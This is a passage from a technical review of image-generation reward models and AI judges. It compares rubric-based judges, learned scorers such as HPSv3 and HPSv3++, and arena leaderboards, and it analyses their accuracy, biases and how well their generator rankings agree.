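| AutoRubric-T2I, rules from HPDv3 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4 → 62.5 | Pick-a-Pic: 62.2 → 61.7 |
| | Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 → 65.4 | Pick-a-Pic: 63.8 → 63.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8 → 70.8 | Pick-a-Pic: 70.3 → 69.0 |
| AutoRubric-T2I, rules from Pick-a-Pic | Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4 → 62.4 | HPDv3: 60.4 → 61.5 |
| | Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 → 67.7 | HPDv3: 62.6 → 62.5 |
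| | Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8 → 71.4 | HPDv3: 65.6 → 66.8 |
| RubricRM | Qwen3.5-4B | 63.3 → 70.5 | GenAI-Bench (votes): 61.9 → 73.2 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 66.9 → 72.0 | GenAI-Bench (votes): 63.4 → 74.1 |

The gains from Auto-Rubric as Reward hold on both tests and on two image-editing benchmarks. The smallest gain on Multimodal RewardBench 2, 38 pairs out of 1,000, exceeds sampling error even if Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistakes with and without the rubric are unrelated.

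The exact size of these gains is less certain. In a separate run on HPDv3, the rubric raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 75.9% to 79.2%, about twice the gain in the table. Scores without a rubric also vary between papers. For Qwen3-VL-8B on HPDv3, Tian and colleagues report 67.2% and count 14,400 test pairs, while Kao and colleagues report 60.4% and count 34,344. This 6.8-point difference is more than twice the gain from the rubric.

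AutoRubric-T2I's gains mostly don't carry over to the second test. Kao and colleagues label both HPDv3 and Pick-a-Pic as in-domain, but for rules fitted to one, the other is outside data. In the six comparisons of this kind, the change ranges from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.2. The rules do reliably make up for most or all of the accuracy that judges lose when they rate one image at a time.

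A list of criteria isn't enough by itself either. Kao and colleagues also tried AutoRule, a method from text evaluation that weights all its rules equally. With Qwen3-VL-8B, it scored 59.1% and 56.4% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, depending on the source of the rules, which was no better than the plain judge. They also adapted Auto-Rubric, the text method that Tian and colleagues built on, to rate images one at a time. Gemini 3 Flash then scored 63.8% and 58.6%, well below the 70.8% it gets when asked which of two images is better. Tian and colleagues' later version may do much better because it shows the judge both images.

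### Criteria, labels and reasoning

RubricRM has the largest gains in the table, but its training also exposed the model to thousands of human labels. Kan and colleagues checked how much the labels alone contribute by training the same models on the same pairs without rubrics:

| Training | MMRB2, 4B | MMRB2, 9B | Votes, 4B | Votes, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.9 | 61.9 | 63.4 |
| Labels only | 65.1 | 66.4 | 68.7 | 71.1 |
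| Imitating rubrics | 70.1 | 70.3 | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| Imitation, then practice | 70.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 74.1 |

(MMRB2 is the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, and "votes" is GenAI-Bench (votes) without ties.)

Training on labels alone accounts for most of the improvement on the votes but almost none on Multimodal RewardBench 2, where nearly all of it comes from the rubrics. An exception is one of the three image-editing benchmarks, where the 4-billion-parameter model trained only on labels scored 85.4% and the one trained to imitate rubrics scored 83.3%.

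This control can't show that the criteria are responsible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger judge, wrote the rubrics along with comments on both images, and a small model might learn as much from the comments without the criteria or weights. Multimodal RewardBench 2 may also favour RubricRM a little, because EvalMuse supplied some of RubricRM's training pairs and 39% of the benchmark's pairs. RubricRM's training data also includes some images from recent generators such as GPT-Image, while the older scorers' training data does not.

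UnifiedReward-Think is a version of UnifiedReward trained with reinforcement fine-tuning to reason before it answers. Its criteria are fixed, so comparing it with the original tests reasoning without a new rubric for each prompt. Tian and colleagues list it at 66.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2 and 68.1% on HPDv3, against 59.8% and 66.0% for the original. In the RubricRM paper, where both versions use Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning adds 7.6 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2 and 3.6 on the votes.

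On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the untrained backbone, Qwen3.5-9B, gets 66.3% in the same table when prompted to reason step by step, slightly above UnifiedReward-Think's 65.5%. On the votes, UnifiedReward-Think leads by 72.8% to 63.3%. Preference training seems to have lowered the original UnifiedReward's accuracy on the newer images, and reasoning mostly restored it.

### Qualities that judges and people weigh differently

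A rubric can fail because the judge marks a criterion wrongly or because it gives the criterion the wrong weight. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, studied both problems. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images from 14 open generators, rating each pair overall and on six separate qualities. Five general models then did the same. GPT-4o agreed with people best, and these are its correlations with the human ratings:

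| Quality | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Requested objects present | 0.50 |
| Composition matches the prompt | 0.47 |
| Overall | 0.46 |
| Anatomy | 0.40 |
| Aesthetics | 0.38 |
| Artifacts | 0.35 |
| Style | 0.34 |

People's overall ratings were closely related to every quality except whether the requested objects were present, the quality GPT-4o judged best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings, however, depended strongly on whether the objects were present. In GPT-4o's ratings, the qualities were nearly unrelated to one another, whereas people who saw a fault in one quality often saw faults in others. People may still care about missing objects. If both images in most pairs contained the requested objects, their presence could rarely decide the choice.

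Another test covered only anatomy, using pictures of a 3D human body with either normal or impossible joint angles. A person got 78.2% right, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 52%, close to guessing. The models often rejected normal but energetic poses, such as kicking a ball. Having them write out the joint angles first did not help. Claude reached 54%, and GPT and Gemini fell to 46%. These are all 2024 models, so the accuracies are weak evidence about current judges, but they show that extra reasoning can't make up for misreading the picture.

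Other evidence on how well models check images against written criteria is more encouraging. In *RubricRL*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini write ten yes-or-no criteria for each of 100 prompts and check images against them. Ten annotators found that 98.1% of the criteria fitted the prompt and that o4-mini's answers matched human judgment 94.8% of the time. The model still miscounted tangled or overlapping objects, such as zebras in a herd.

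That 94.8% is not comparable with pairwise accuracy. If images met 90% of the criteria, a grader that always answered yes would be right 90% of the time. Comparing two images also takes 20 answers. If errors were independent, all 20 would be right only 34% of the time (0.948²⁰), although many errors would not change which image scores higher.

Feng and colleagues compared their score with HPSv2 on human choices between two images, and their score matched those choices more often. However, they tested each score on images from the generator trained with that score, so the two scores were not tested on the same pairs.

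The right weights also depend on whose preferences a test records. A single set of weights can't suit both annotators who put faithfulness first and those who put attractiveness first. Such differences may be why AutoRubric-T2I's rules transfer poorly between HPDv3 and Pick-a-Pic.

### The case for scorers

Running a single learned scorer takes much less computation than checking written criteria. Kao and colleagues estimate that a CLIP-based scorer needs about 150 billion arithmetic operations per image, and a scorer built on a vision-language model about 24 trillion. AutoRubric-T2I checks 20 rules separately and needs about 510 trillion, roughly 3,400 times as many as the CLIP-based scorer, but its setup requires only 256 labelled pairs and two to four hours on four graphics cards. The extra computation per image is reasonable for evaluating a few thousand images but less so for training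 a generator, which can require scoring millions.

Judges that compare two images at a time also scale poorly to many candidates. Scoring each image separately ranks 64 images with 64 scores, but comparing every pair takes 2,016 judgments, or twice that to cover both orders. A knockout tournament needs only 63 judgments to pick a winner, but one wrong judgment can eliminate the best image.

Models that compare two images should be tested with the images in both orders. On HPDv3, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the preferred image 91.7% of the time with the images in their original order and 61.5% with them swapped, so it changed its answer on at least 30% of pairs. Tian and colleagues' rubric narrowed this gap only from 30.2 to 27.8 points, although they say it substantially suppresses the bias. Adding labelled examples to the instructions narrowed the gap to 8.9 points and raised average accuracy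 to 90.8%, but those examples came from HPDv3's own training data, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on other datasets. AutoRubric-T2I avoids order bias, as does any model that scores each image separately.

Scorers also match or beat judges on some outside tests. In the study by Parthasarathy and colleagues, PickScore's correlation with people's overall ratings was 0.50, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.46. The results that Kan and colleagues report include much newer judges:

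| Model | GenAI-Bench (votes) | Votes confirmed by experts | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 68.8 | 78.1 | 55.0 |
| PickScore | 70.0 | 79.2 | 57.6 |
| HPSv3 | 70.9 | 81.0 | 60.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2 | 74.2 | 67.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.8 | 75.3 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9 | 84.8 | 74.4 |
| RubricRM, 9B | 74.1 | 84.5 | 72.0 |

All three scorers predict the votes better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 do, although they trail both models by 7 to 16 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2. The scorers also lead on the confirmed votes, which three experts all agreed with, so careless voting doesn't explain the reversal. A more likely reason is that the votes always compare images from two different generators, all from 2024 or earlier, while more than half the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2 come from a single recent generator.

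RubricRM beats HPSv3 by 11.8 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2 but by only 3.2 on the votes. For images like those in the votes, a rubric is only slightly more accurate than a scorer, which needs a fraction of the compute.

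## Do scorers rank generators as arena voters do?

The largest public record of which generators people prefer comes from arenas, sites where people vote between two images without knowing which generators made them. A scorer that ranked generators in the same order as an arena would be useful for comparing them, even if it mispredicted many individual votes.

### How votes become scores

On the website Arena, formerly LMArena, a user types a prompt, sees images from two unnamed generators and votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear only after the vote, and votes cast with the names visible don't count towards the ranking. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives each generator a single score. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the rankings, also reweights the votes to rank generators with few votes fairly.

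The formula is the one used to train most scorers, but on a wider scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(a − b)/400))

One unit on a scorer's scale equals about 174 arena points. A generator should win about 53% of the votes against a rival it leads by 20 points, 60% with a lead of 69 points, and 76% with a lead of 200 points. In August, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) advertised a gain of 79 points over the previous version. With that lead, the new version should win about 61% of the votes between the two.

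Each score has a confidence interval, from which Arena works out the best and worst rank a generator could have. The top of LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2026) on 9 January is a convenient example:

| Maker | Score | Interval | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1243 | 1238–1248 | 1–2 |
| Google | 1236 | 1230–1242 | 1–3 |
| Google | 1232 | 1227–1237 | 2–3 |

The intervals for the first and third generators don't overlap, but the second generator's interval overlaps both. The first generator could therefore rank first or second, the second could have any of the three ranks, and the third could rank second or third. The only order among the top three that can be established from these roughly 122,000 votes is that the first generator is ahead of the third. Arena still counts those two as tied, because its rule is that generators are tied if their possible ranks overlap, and both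 could rank second.

Only differences between scores are meaningful. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* gave GPT Image 2 a score of 1339 in June and 1171 in late September 2026, but its lead over GPT Image 1.5 barely changed, from 74 points to 66.

### The main image arenas in late 2026

Arena and Artificial Analysis run two of the largest image arenas. By 29 November, Arena (2026) had collected 953,510 votes on 88 generators for art prompts alone. Artificial Analysis's September leaderboard lists 165 generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to systems released that month. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst leads both.

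Voters on the two sites answer slightly different questions. Arena's users write their own prompts and pick the image they prefer, by whatever standard they like. On Artificial Analysis, voters choose the image that best reflects the prompt, according to Hugging Face's 2024 post *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena*. The images come from a collection of over 700 per generator. If voters follow the instruction, a beautiful image that leaves out half the request should do better on Arena than on Artificial Analysis.

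Neither site draws a random sample of the public. Arena describes its voters as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, and lets each vote as often as they like. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a third platform, aimed at a Chinese audience.

The prompts are a skewed sample too. Arena analysed more than 4 million of them and classed about 43% as photorealistic or cinematic and about 10% as 3D modelling, with some prompts in several categories. About 15% were noise, such as requests for a video or a résumé. Votes on the noisy prompts are nearly random, which narrows the gaps between generators. For example, if 15% of votes are random, a generator that wins 64% of the other votes, a lead of 100 points, will win only 62% overall, a lead of 84 points. When Arena removed the noisy prompts, strong generators gained points and weak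 ones lost them.

The mix of votes also keeps changing. Arena's image rankings have included votes from the site's Agent Mode since 26 October, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

### Why a weak scorer can still rank generators

Suppose people prefer generator A to generator B on 60% of prompts. Suppose also that a scorer picks the image people prefer 60% of the time, which is about HPSv3's accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2, and that its errors are random. The scorer then picks A's image when people prefer A's and the scorer is right, or when people prefer B's and the scorer is wrong.

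0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

The scorer therefore picks A on 52% of prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.5 points, so 52% is four standard errors above an even split. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 1.6 points, and B could easily come out ahead by chance.

More generally, if people prefer A with probability p and the scorer is right with probability q, it picks A with probability

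½ + ½(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

In the example, people prefer A by 20 points, 60% to 40%. Because 2q − 1 is 0.2, A's lead under the scorer is a fifth as large, or 4 points. Detecting a lead a fifth as large takes 25 times as many prompts, so 10,000 scored prompts detect A's lead about as reliably as 400 human votes.

Using more prompts is worthwhile because scoring takes little compute, but the number needed grows as generators get closer in arena rating. When two generators are 20 arena points apart, people prefer the better one 52.9% of the time and this scorer picks it 50.6% of the time. It would take about 29,000 prompts for the better generator's expected lead under this scorer to reach two standard errors.

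The assumption that errors are random matters far more. Suppose the same scorer is biased towards B's style, perhaps its glossy colours, and picks B on a random 10% of prompts whatever the images show. The share of prompts on which it picks A then falls from 52% to 0.9 × 52% = 46.8%. With 10,000 prompts, the 95% interval is about 45.8% to 47.8%, which is entirely below 50%, so the scorer wrongly ranks B above A. Adding prompts narrows the interval but does not correct the ranking. A bias that affects 4% of prompts is enough to cancel A's lead.

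Pairwise accuracy would hardly reveal the problem, even though it reverses the ranking. On the affected prompts, the scorer is still right the 40% of the time that people prefer B, so its overall accuracy falls only from 60% to 58%. A two-point difference would go unnoticed in most of the accuracy tables in the scorers' own papers.

Automated arenas have the same weakness. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has a judge compare each pair of images in both orders, forces it to choose, and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results. Swapping the order addresses a preference for whichever image comes first, but not a preference for one generator's style.

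### The ranking study in the HPSv3 paper

To test how well scorers rank generators, Ma and colleagues made images with 11 generators for 12,000 prompts, 1,000 in each of 12 categories. They ranked the generators by each scorer's results and compared these rankings with a human one. The intervals below are not from the paper and use the standard approximation for a correlation, which is rough for so few generators.

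| Method | Spearman correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.30 | −0.37 to 0.76 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.76 | 0.29 to 0.93 |
| ImageReward | 0.77 | 0.32 to 0.94 |
| PickScore | 0.81 | 0.41 to 0.95 |
| HPSv2 | 0.87 | 0.57 to 0.97 |
| HPSv3 | 0.94 | 0.78 to 0.98 |

As the averaging argument predicts, all three older scorers do well here even though none gets more than 66% of pairs right on HPDv3. The uncertainty in these intervals comes from having only 11 generators, so the 12,000 prompts do not narrow them. Another set of 11 could put the scorers in a different order. If two rankings are identical, moving one generator three places in one of them lowers the correlation by 0.05, so HPSv3's lead of 0.07 over HPSv2 could be due to the placement of one or two generators.

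There may have been only ten generators. The paper's text gives HPSv3's Kendall correlation as 0.8222, which is 37/45, and ten generators make 45 pairs. Eleven would make 55 pairs, which could not give 0.8222 unless there were ties.

A bigger problem is that Ma and colleagues credit the human ranking to "human annotation" without saying who the people were, how many took part or how many images they compared. If they were the annotators who labelled HPDv3, the test measures agreement with the group whose choices trained HPSv3. Seven of the 11 generators also supplied training images for HPSv3, so it may have learned how people rate those seven. HPSv2's training images came from only one of the 11, Stable Diffusion 2.0, so its 0.87 is the more impressive result as a test on unfamiliar generators.

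The aesthetic predictor, which does not take the prompt as input, reaches 0.76, level with ImageReward. The human ranking must therefore follow general visual quality closely, so it would be a poor test of whether a scorer detects that a generator fails to follow prompts.

### HPSv3's order and the arenas' order

HPSv3 puts Kolors first, with an average score of 10.55, and Gemini 2.0 Flash seventh, with 9.21. The September board at Artificial Analysis has neither of them, only a later version of Kolors. It does list five of the 11 generators and a close relative of a sixth:

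| Generator | HPSv3 average | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity | 10.26 | 874 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 10.43 | 841 |
| Playground v2.5 | 10.27 | 776 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 5.31 | 720 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 8.20 | 677 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 (HPSv3) or 2.1 (arena) | −0.24 | 548 |

The Spearman correlation between the two columns is 0.77, which a random order of six generators would match or beat about one time in 20. Much of the agreement comes from the last row, which is easy to rank correctly. Without that row, the correlation is 0.60, which a random order of five would match or beat about one time in six.

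Both columns put FLUX.1 dev, Infinity and Playground v2.5 in the top half. They disagree most clearly about Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Stable Diffusion XL. Arena voters prefer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium by 43 points, or 56% of the time, and the two models' intervals don't overlap. HPSv3 scores Stable Diffusion XL higher by an average of 2.89. If these are read as Bradley–Terry scores, Stable Diffusion XL has a 95% chance of winning on a prompt with that average gap, or somewhat less after allowing for the spread that HPSv3 attaches to each score.

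With 12,000 prompts, the gap is too large to be due to chance. HPSv3 may be biased against something in Stable Diffusion 3's images. But it was trained on about 49,000 images from each of these two generators, so it may just as well be right about what HPDv3's annotators preferred. In that case, the rankings disagree because the annotators and arena voters have different preferences, or because the prompts and generator settings differed.

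Arena's November board for art prompts ranks a compressed version of FLUX.1 dev 85th of 88 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 86th, the same order as HPSv3's. The order depends on the prompts, though. Arena's April 2026 boards name only the makers, but Google's lowest-rated generator and the one Black Forest Labs entry marked "Open" are very probably Gemini 2.0 Flash and FLUX.1 dev. If so, FLUX.1 dev leads by 28 points on the board for photorealistic prompts, and Gemini leads by 44 on the board for text rendering. HPSv3's 12 categories include food, plants and transportation but not text in images, so its benchmark is unlikely to reflect Gemini's advantage in text rendering.

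### Arena-T2I Hard

A scorer's ranking can also differ from an arena's because the voters missed something. *Arena-T2I Hard*, published in June 2026 by researchers at the company behind Arena and at UCLA, tests how faithfully generators follow long requests from the arena's users. The researchers took prompts submitted between January and March 2026, removed unsafe, private and unusable ones, and picked 310 of the longest and most detailed. These average 2,522 characters, about four times the average for a random sample of arena prompts.

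Gemini 3 Pro turns each prompt into a checklist of about 30 yes-or-no questions, and some questions depend on others. For "a red cat sitting on a blue chair", the checklist is:

1. Is there a cat?
2. Is the cat red? (depends on 1)
3. Is there a chair?
4. Is the chair blue? (depends on 3)
5. Is the cat sitting on the chair? (depends on 1 and 3)

If the image shows a red dog on a blue chair, question 1 fails, so questions 2 and 5 automatically fail too. The image scores 2 out of 5. Without the dependencies, a judge might answer yes to question 2 or 5 because of the dog.

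Gemini 3 Flash answers the questions, and a generator's score is its share of yes answers. On 1,810 questions about other images, made by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Gemini's answers matched one human annotator's 93.0% of the time. Always answering yes would have matched on about 70% of them. The check doesn't cover the generators being ranked, which are much stronger than Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

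The table lists the checklist scores of the 11 generators beside their scores in the two arenas. The Arena column is from the paper, and the last column is from September.

| Generator | Checklist | Arena | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 1244 | 1100 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 1170 | 1020 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.796 | 1242 | 1105 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 1109 | 983 |
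| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 1132 | 1015 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.768 | 1152 | 986 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.722 | 1115 | 1010 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 1148 | 997 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 1130 | 910 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 0.609 | 1151 | 944 |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 0.523 | 1049 | 897 |

(Grok Imagine is a March 2026 version in the first two columns and a January one in the last.)

The checklist and Arena rankings in *Arena-T2I Hard* partly agree, so the abstract's claim that high arena rankings fail to predict faithfulness is too strong. The same three generators lead both rankings, Ideogram is last in both, and the Spearman correlation is 0.64. Most of the disagreement comes from Recraft V4, which is fourth on the checklist but tenth of the 11 on Arena, and HunyuanImage 3.0, which is tenth on the checklist but fifth on Arena. Leaving those two out raises the correlation to 0.87, although dropping the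 worst misfits always raises a correlation.

The researchers' explanation is that people sometimes put looks ahead of details. The prompts could also explain the disagreement, since the arena scores come from all kinds of prompts and the checklist scores only from very hard ones. Two older checklist benchmarks, DPG-Bench and DSG, use much easier prompts, and their scores for the same 11 generators have correlations of 0.67 and 0.62 with the arena scores. The long, hard prompts therefore don't seem to be the main reason for the disagreement.

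HunyuanImage 3.0's results also support the researchers' explanation. On the 21 prompts mostly about text in the image, it satisfies only 47% of the checklist, the lowest share of any generator, while Recraft V4 satisfies 82%. On Arena's April board for text rendering, Tencent's only entry has 1150 points, almost the same as its 1152 for photorealistic prompts. The better of Recraft's two entries, presumably V4, has 1125. Voters apparently liked Hunyuan's images despite the errors, or didn't read the text closely. The comparison is only suggestive, because 21 prompts is a small sample and the board also covers far easier requests.

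The checklist may favor Gemini models, because one wrote the questions, another answered them, and a third ranked first among the generators. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write new checklists, and no generator moved by more than one place. But Gemini 3 Flash still answered the questions, so this test doesn't rule out bias in the answers. A general preference for Google's images seems unlikely, because Google's two Imagen generators ranked eighth and ninth.

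### The arena as a standard

A vote takes a few seconds and records only a winner. Zheng and colleagues object that such coarse votes don't capture how strongly someone prefers an image or what its strengths and weaknesses are. A voter faced with 30 requirements is unlikely to check them all. Votes can still record what people like at a glance, which may be all that some users of a scorer want to predict.

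Arena also has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. It sells evaluations to them and, according to its *How It Works*, shares some user feedback with developers. Developers can test several unreleased versions under code names before choosing one to publish. Choosing the version with the highest score probably has a small direct effect. If five versions were equally good and each score had an interval of 8 points either way, the highest would be about 5 points too high on average, which changes an expected win rate by less than one percentage point. Repeated feedback from the same voters could matter more, because developers can use it to tune a generator to those voters' taste. A scorer trained on other people's choices would then rank that generator lower than the arena does, even if both rankings were accurate for their own groups.

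Rankings can also shift without any change in the generators. In June, Artificial Analysis scored HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 and GPT Image 1.5 both at 1265. By late September, HiDream was 85 points behind. HiDream had joined the board less than a month before the June ranking, so its early score rested on fewer votes, but in September even generators with only 2,000 votes had intervals of about 10 points either way. A change in the method, the prompts or the voters is a likelier cause than the smaller number of early votes. Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* now gives the benchmark's version as 2.1.

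The two arenas don't fully agree with each other either. For the 11 generators in the table above, the Spearman correlation between their scores is 0.73. They even disagree about the two generators that cause most of the trouble for the checklist: Arena has HunyuanImage 3.0 ahead of Recraft V4 by 42 points, and Artificial Analysis has it behind by 39. (A second Hunyuan entry, served through Tencent's own cloud, is level with Recraft there. Using it instead gives a correlation of 0.77.)

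A scorer that reached about 0.73 with Arena on these generators would therefore agree with Arena's voters as well as another arena does. HPSv3's 0.94 is not a fair comparison, because some of its 11 generators are very easy to tell apart, which makes any two rankings of them more likely to match. The generators in HPSv3's list that are also on the Artificial Analysis board span 326 points there, even with Stable Diffusion 2.1 substituted for 2.0, while the 11 in *Arena-T2I Hard* span only 195 on Arena.

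The checklist agrees better with Artificial Analysis, at 0.85, than with Arena, at 0.64. Artificial Analysis voters may pay more attention to the prompt's details because they are asked which image best reflects it. But with 11 generators, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

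## Newer generators and unfamiliar prompts

A few tests come closer to separating the effects of new generators and new prompts, for example by taking every pair from one new generator or by keeping the image and changing the prompt.

### The fall from HPDv2 to HPDv3

Ma and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy from HPDv2 to HPDv3, which adds newer generators, as a measure of robustness. Their accuracy table gives these falls, in points:

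| Model | Fall from HPDv2 to HPDv3 |
|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 8.5 |
| HPS | 13.8 |
| PickScore | 14.2 |
| ImageReward | 15.4 |
| CLIP | 16.5 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 16.9 |
| HPSv2 | 18.0 |
| MPS | 19.2 |

(The paper's text gives 19.1 for MPS. It also puts HPSv3 19.3% ahead of HPSv2 on HPDv3, where the table gives 17.8%.)

Much of the scorers' drop in accuracy seems to come from how easy HPDv2 is. If the drop came from learning from outdated images, models without preference training should hold up better, but plain CLIP falls 16.5 points and the aesthetic predictor falls 16.9. CLIP would probably fall further if it had not already reached chance.

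The annotators and the filtering also changed. HPDv3 keeps pairs on which people largely agreed, which should make their choices easier to predict, so the new images and prompts may have reduced the scorers' accuracy by more than the table shows.

In one ablation, Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3's architecture on one older dataset at a time, and it fell 15.3 to 17.1 points, about as much as the older scorers. In another, they trained three architectures on the full mix, which includes HPDv3 pairs. The 7-billion-parameter model fell 8.5 points, a 2-billion-parameter version 14.5 and a CLIP model 18.8. HPSv3's small fall thus depends on both HPDv3's own training pairs and a large model. It provides little evidence of how HPSv3 would do on generators it has never seen.

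HPDv3 contains the data for such a test. Its test set includes 400 images each from CogView4 and PixArt-Σ, two generators absent from its training set. Accuracy on pairs with those images could be compared with accuracy on the other pairs, but the published figures combine the two groups.

### HPSv3++ and pairs from a single new generator

*HPSv3++* (June 2026), which introduces HPSv3's successor, comes closer to isolating the effect of the generator. Its dataset, HPDv3++, has about 185,000 prompts with six images each, all from Qwen-Image, a 2025 generator absent from HPDv3. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six images twice, once for how well they followed the prompt and once for aesthetics, and each best image was paired with the corresponding worst.

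A scorer can't do well on HPDv3++ pairs by recognising the better generator. The two sets of labels also separate how good an image looks from how well it matches the prompt. But each pair consists of the best and worst of six images, which differ more in quality than two images drawn at random, so accuracy on HPDv3++ probably overstates how well a scorer ranks a generator's ordinary output.

| Model | HPDv3 | HPDv3++ aesthetics | HPDv3++ text-following |
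|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48.6 | 51.8 | 55.5 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 58.5 | 63.6 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| HPSv3 rebuilt on Qwen3-VL | 77.6 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| The same after stage 1 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
| The same after stage 2 (HPSv3++) | **86.7** | **79.1** | **88.1** |

ImageReward, the oldest scorer here, does no worse on Qwen-Image's pictures than on HPDv3. New images alone don't seem to make it fail, although the wide gap between best and worst may hide some decline in its performance.

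### Score spread as a sign of unfamiliar images

HPSv3++ also proposes detecting unfamiliar images without labels, by taking the standard deviation of the scores given to several images for one prompt. For HPSv3, this spread averaged 2.79 on Qwen-Image's pictures and 3.53 on those of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the paper counts as familiar. (HPDv3's list of generators includes versions 1.1 and 1.4, but not 1.5.) After retraining on Qwen-Image pairs, the spread doubled to 5.63 on Qwen-Image but rose only slightly, to 3.65, on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

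Scores may also have a small spread because the generator's images for a prompt are about equally good. A large spread doesn't mean high accuracy, because doubling every score doubles the spread without changing any ranking. Bradley–Terry training pushes the scores of each pair apart, so a wider spread on Qwen-Image is expected after training on Qwen-Image pairs.

The paper's check fits this more cautious reading. Training the model to widen the spread of its scores on unlabelled images did not improve its HPDv3 accuracy, which stayed at about 77.5% for 3,000 steps. Training it to narrow the spread lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 75.5%.

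### How the first stage limits forgetting

Retraining on new images can erase what a model learned from old ones. To limit this, each step of the first stage computes two gradients, which describe how the loss changes as the weights change. One comes from a batch of new pairs (g_new) and the other from a batch of HPDv3 pairs (g_ref). If their inner product is positive, a step that helps with the new pairs also helps with the old ones, and the step goes ahead as usual. Otherwise the method removes the part that conflicts:

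g = g_new − (g_new · g_ref / ‖g_ref‖²) g_ref

If a model has two weights, with g_new = (3, −1) and g_ref = (0, 2), the inner product is −2, so g = (3, −1) + ½ × (0, 2) = (3, 0). The step changes the first weight but not the second, because the two batches give the second weight gradients with opposite signs.

The model lost only 1.1 points on HPDv3 in this stage while gaining 7.5 and 12.4 on the new pairs. The projection may not fully explain this result, since the developers also used a very low learning rate and went through the data only once. Their ablation table has no run with ordinary fine-tuning for comparison.

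### Where the gain on HPDv3 comes from

The second stage added nine or ten points, which accounts for all or nearly all of the model's 9.8-point gain over HPSv3 on HPDv3. After the first stage, which used 191,000 human-labelled pairs from the new generator, the model scored 76.5% according to the ablation table, or about 77.5% according to the text.

That stage gives the scorer two extra inputs. The first is an estimate of how capable the image generator is, which a small network called the capability encoder computes from the images. The second is a number for how far the generator has progressed in training against a scorer. Both inputs rescale and shift the features the scorer uses to compute its score, so the same image can get different scores when these inputs change. Changing only the training-progress number for the same images raised the spread on Qwen-Image from 0.99 to 1.21, which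 is another reason not to read spread as a measure of skill.

The second stage uses the aesthetic labels from HPDv3++ and a large set of unlabelled images. About 12,000 prompts have images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and Qwen-Image. Part of the loss is a Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of images that come from different generators and have no human label. Presumably the image from the more capable generator counts as the winner.

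A scorer trained this way could learn to favour the better generator, which would raise its accuracy on HPDv3, whose pairs compare different generators. It would also raise its accuracy on "GenAI-Bench", the other test with a large gain, where HPSv3++ gets 76.3% and HPSv3 gets 70.8%. Two benchmarks have that name, and the paper doesn't specify which it used. It is almost certainly GenAI-Bench (votes) with ties dropped, because the paper's figures for HPSv3 and PickScore are within 0.1 points of those Kan and colleagues report for that test. Those votes also always compare two generators.

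HPSv3++ scores 66.0% on ImageReward's test set, where every image comes from Stable Diffusion, and 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic. Both scores are slightly lower than HPSv3's.

The second stage also adds 8.3 points on text-following in HPDv3++, where both images come from Qwen-Image. This gain doesn't fit the explanation above, and it is puzzling on any account because the second-stage labels cover only aesthetics. The paper is also inconsistent about the source of those labels, which is HPDv3 according to the caption of its training diagram. If the caption is right, part of the gain on HPDv3 would come from more training on HPDv3.

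The ablations vary only how the capability encoder is trained. An encoder trained beforehand to recognise the source generator and then frozen gives 77.8% on HPDv3. Continuing to train it raises this to 81.8%, and starting from random weights gives 86.7%. Giving the scorer only the generator's identity therefore adds little. Training without the loss on pairs from different generators, or testing on the same-generator pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, would show whether that loss produces the gain.

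### Labels checked by HPSv3 itself

HPDv3++ excludes any human label that two automatic checkers, HPSv3 and the judge Qwen3-VL-32B, both disagreed with. Its developers call this conservative, and it surely removes some careless answers, but it also favours the two checkers and any model that resembles them.

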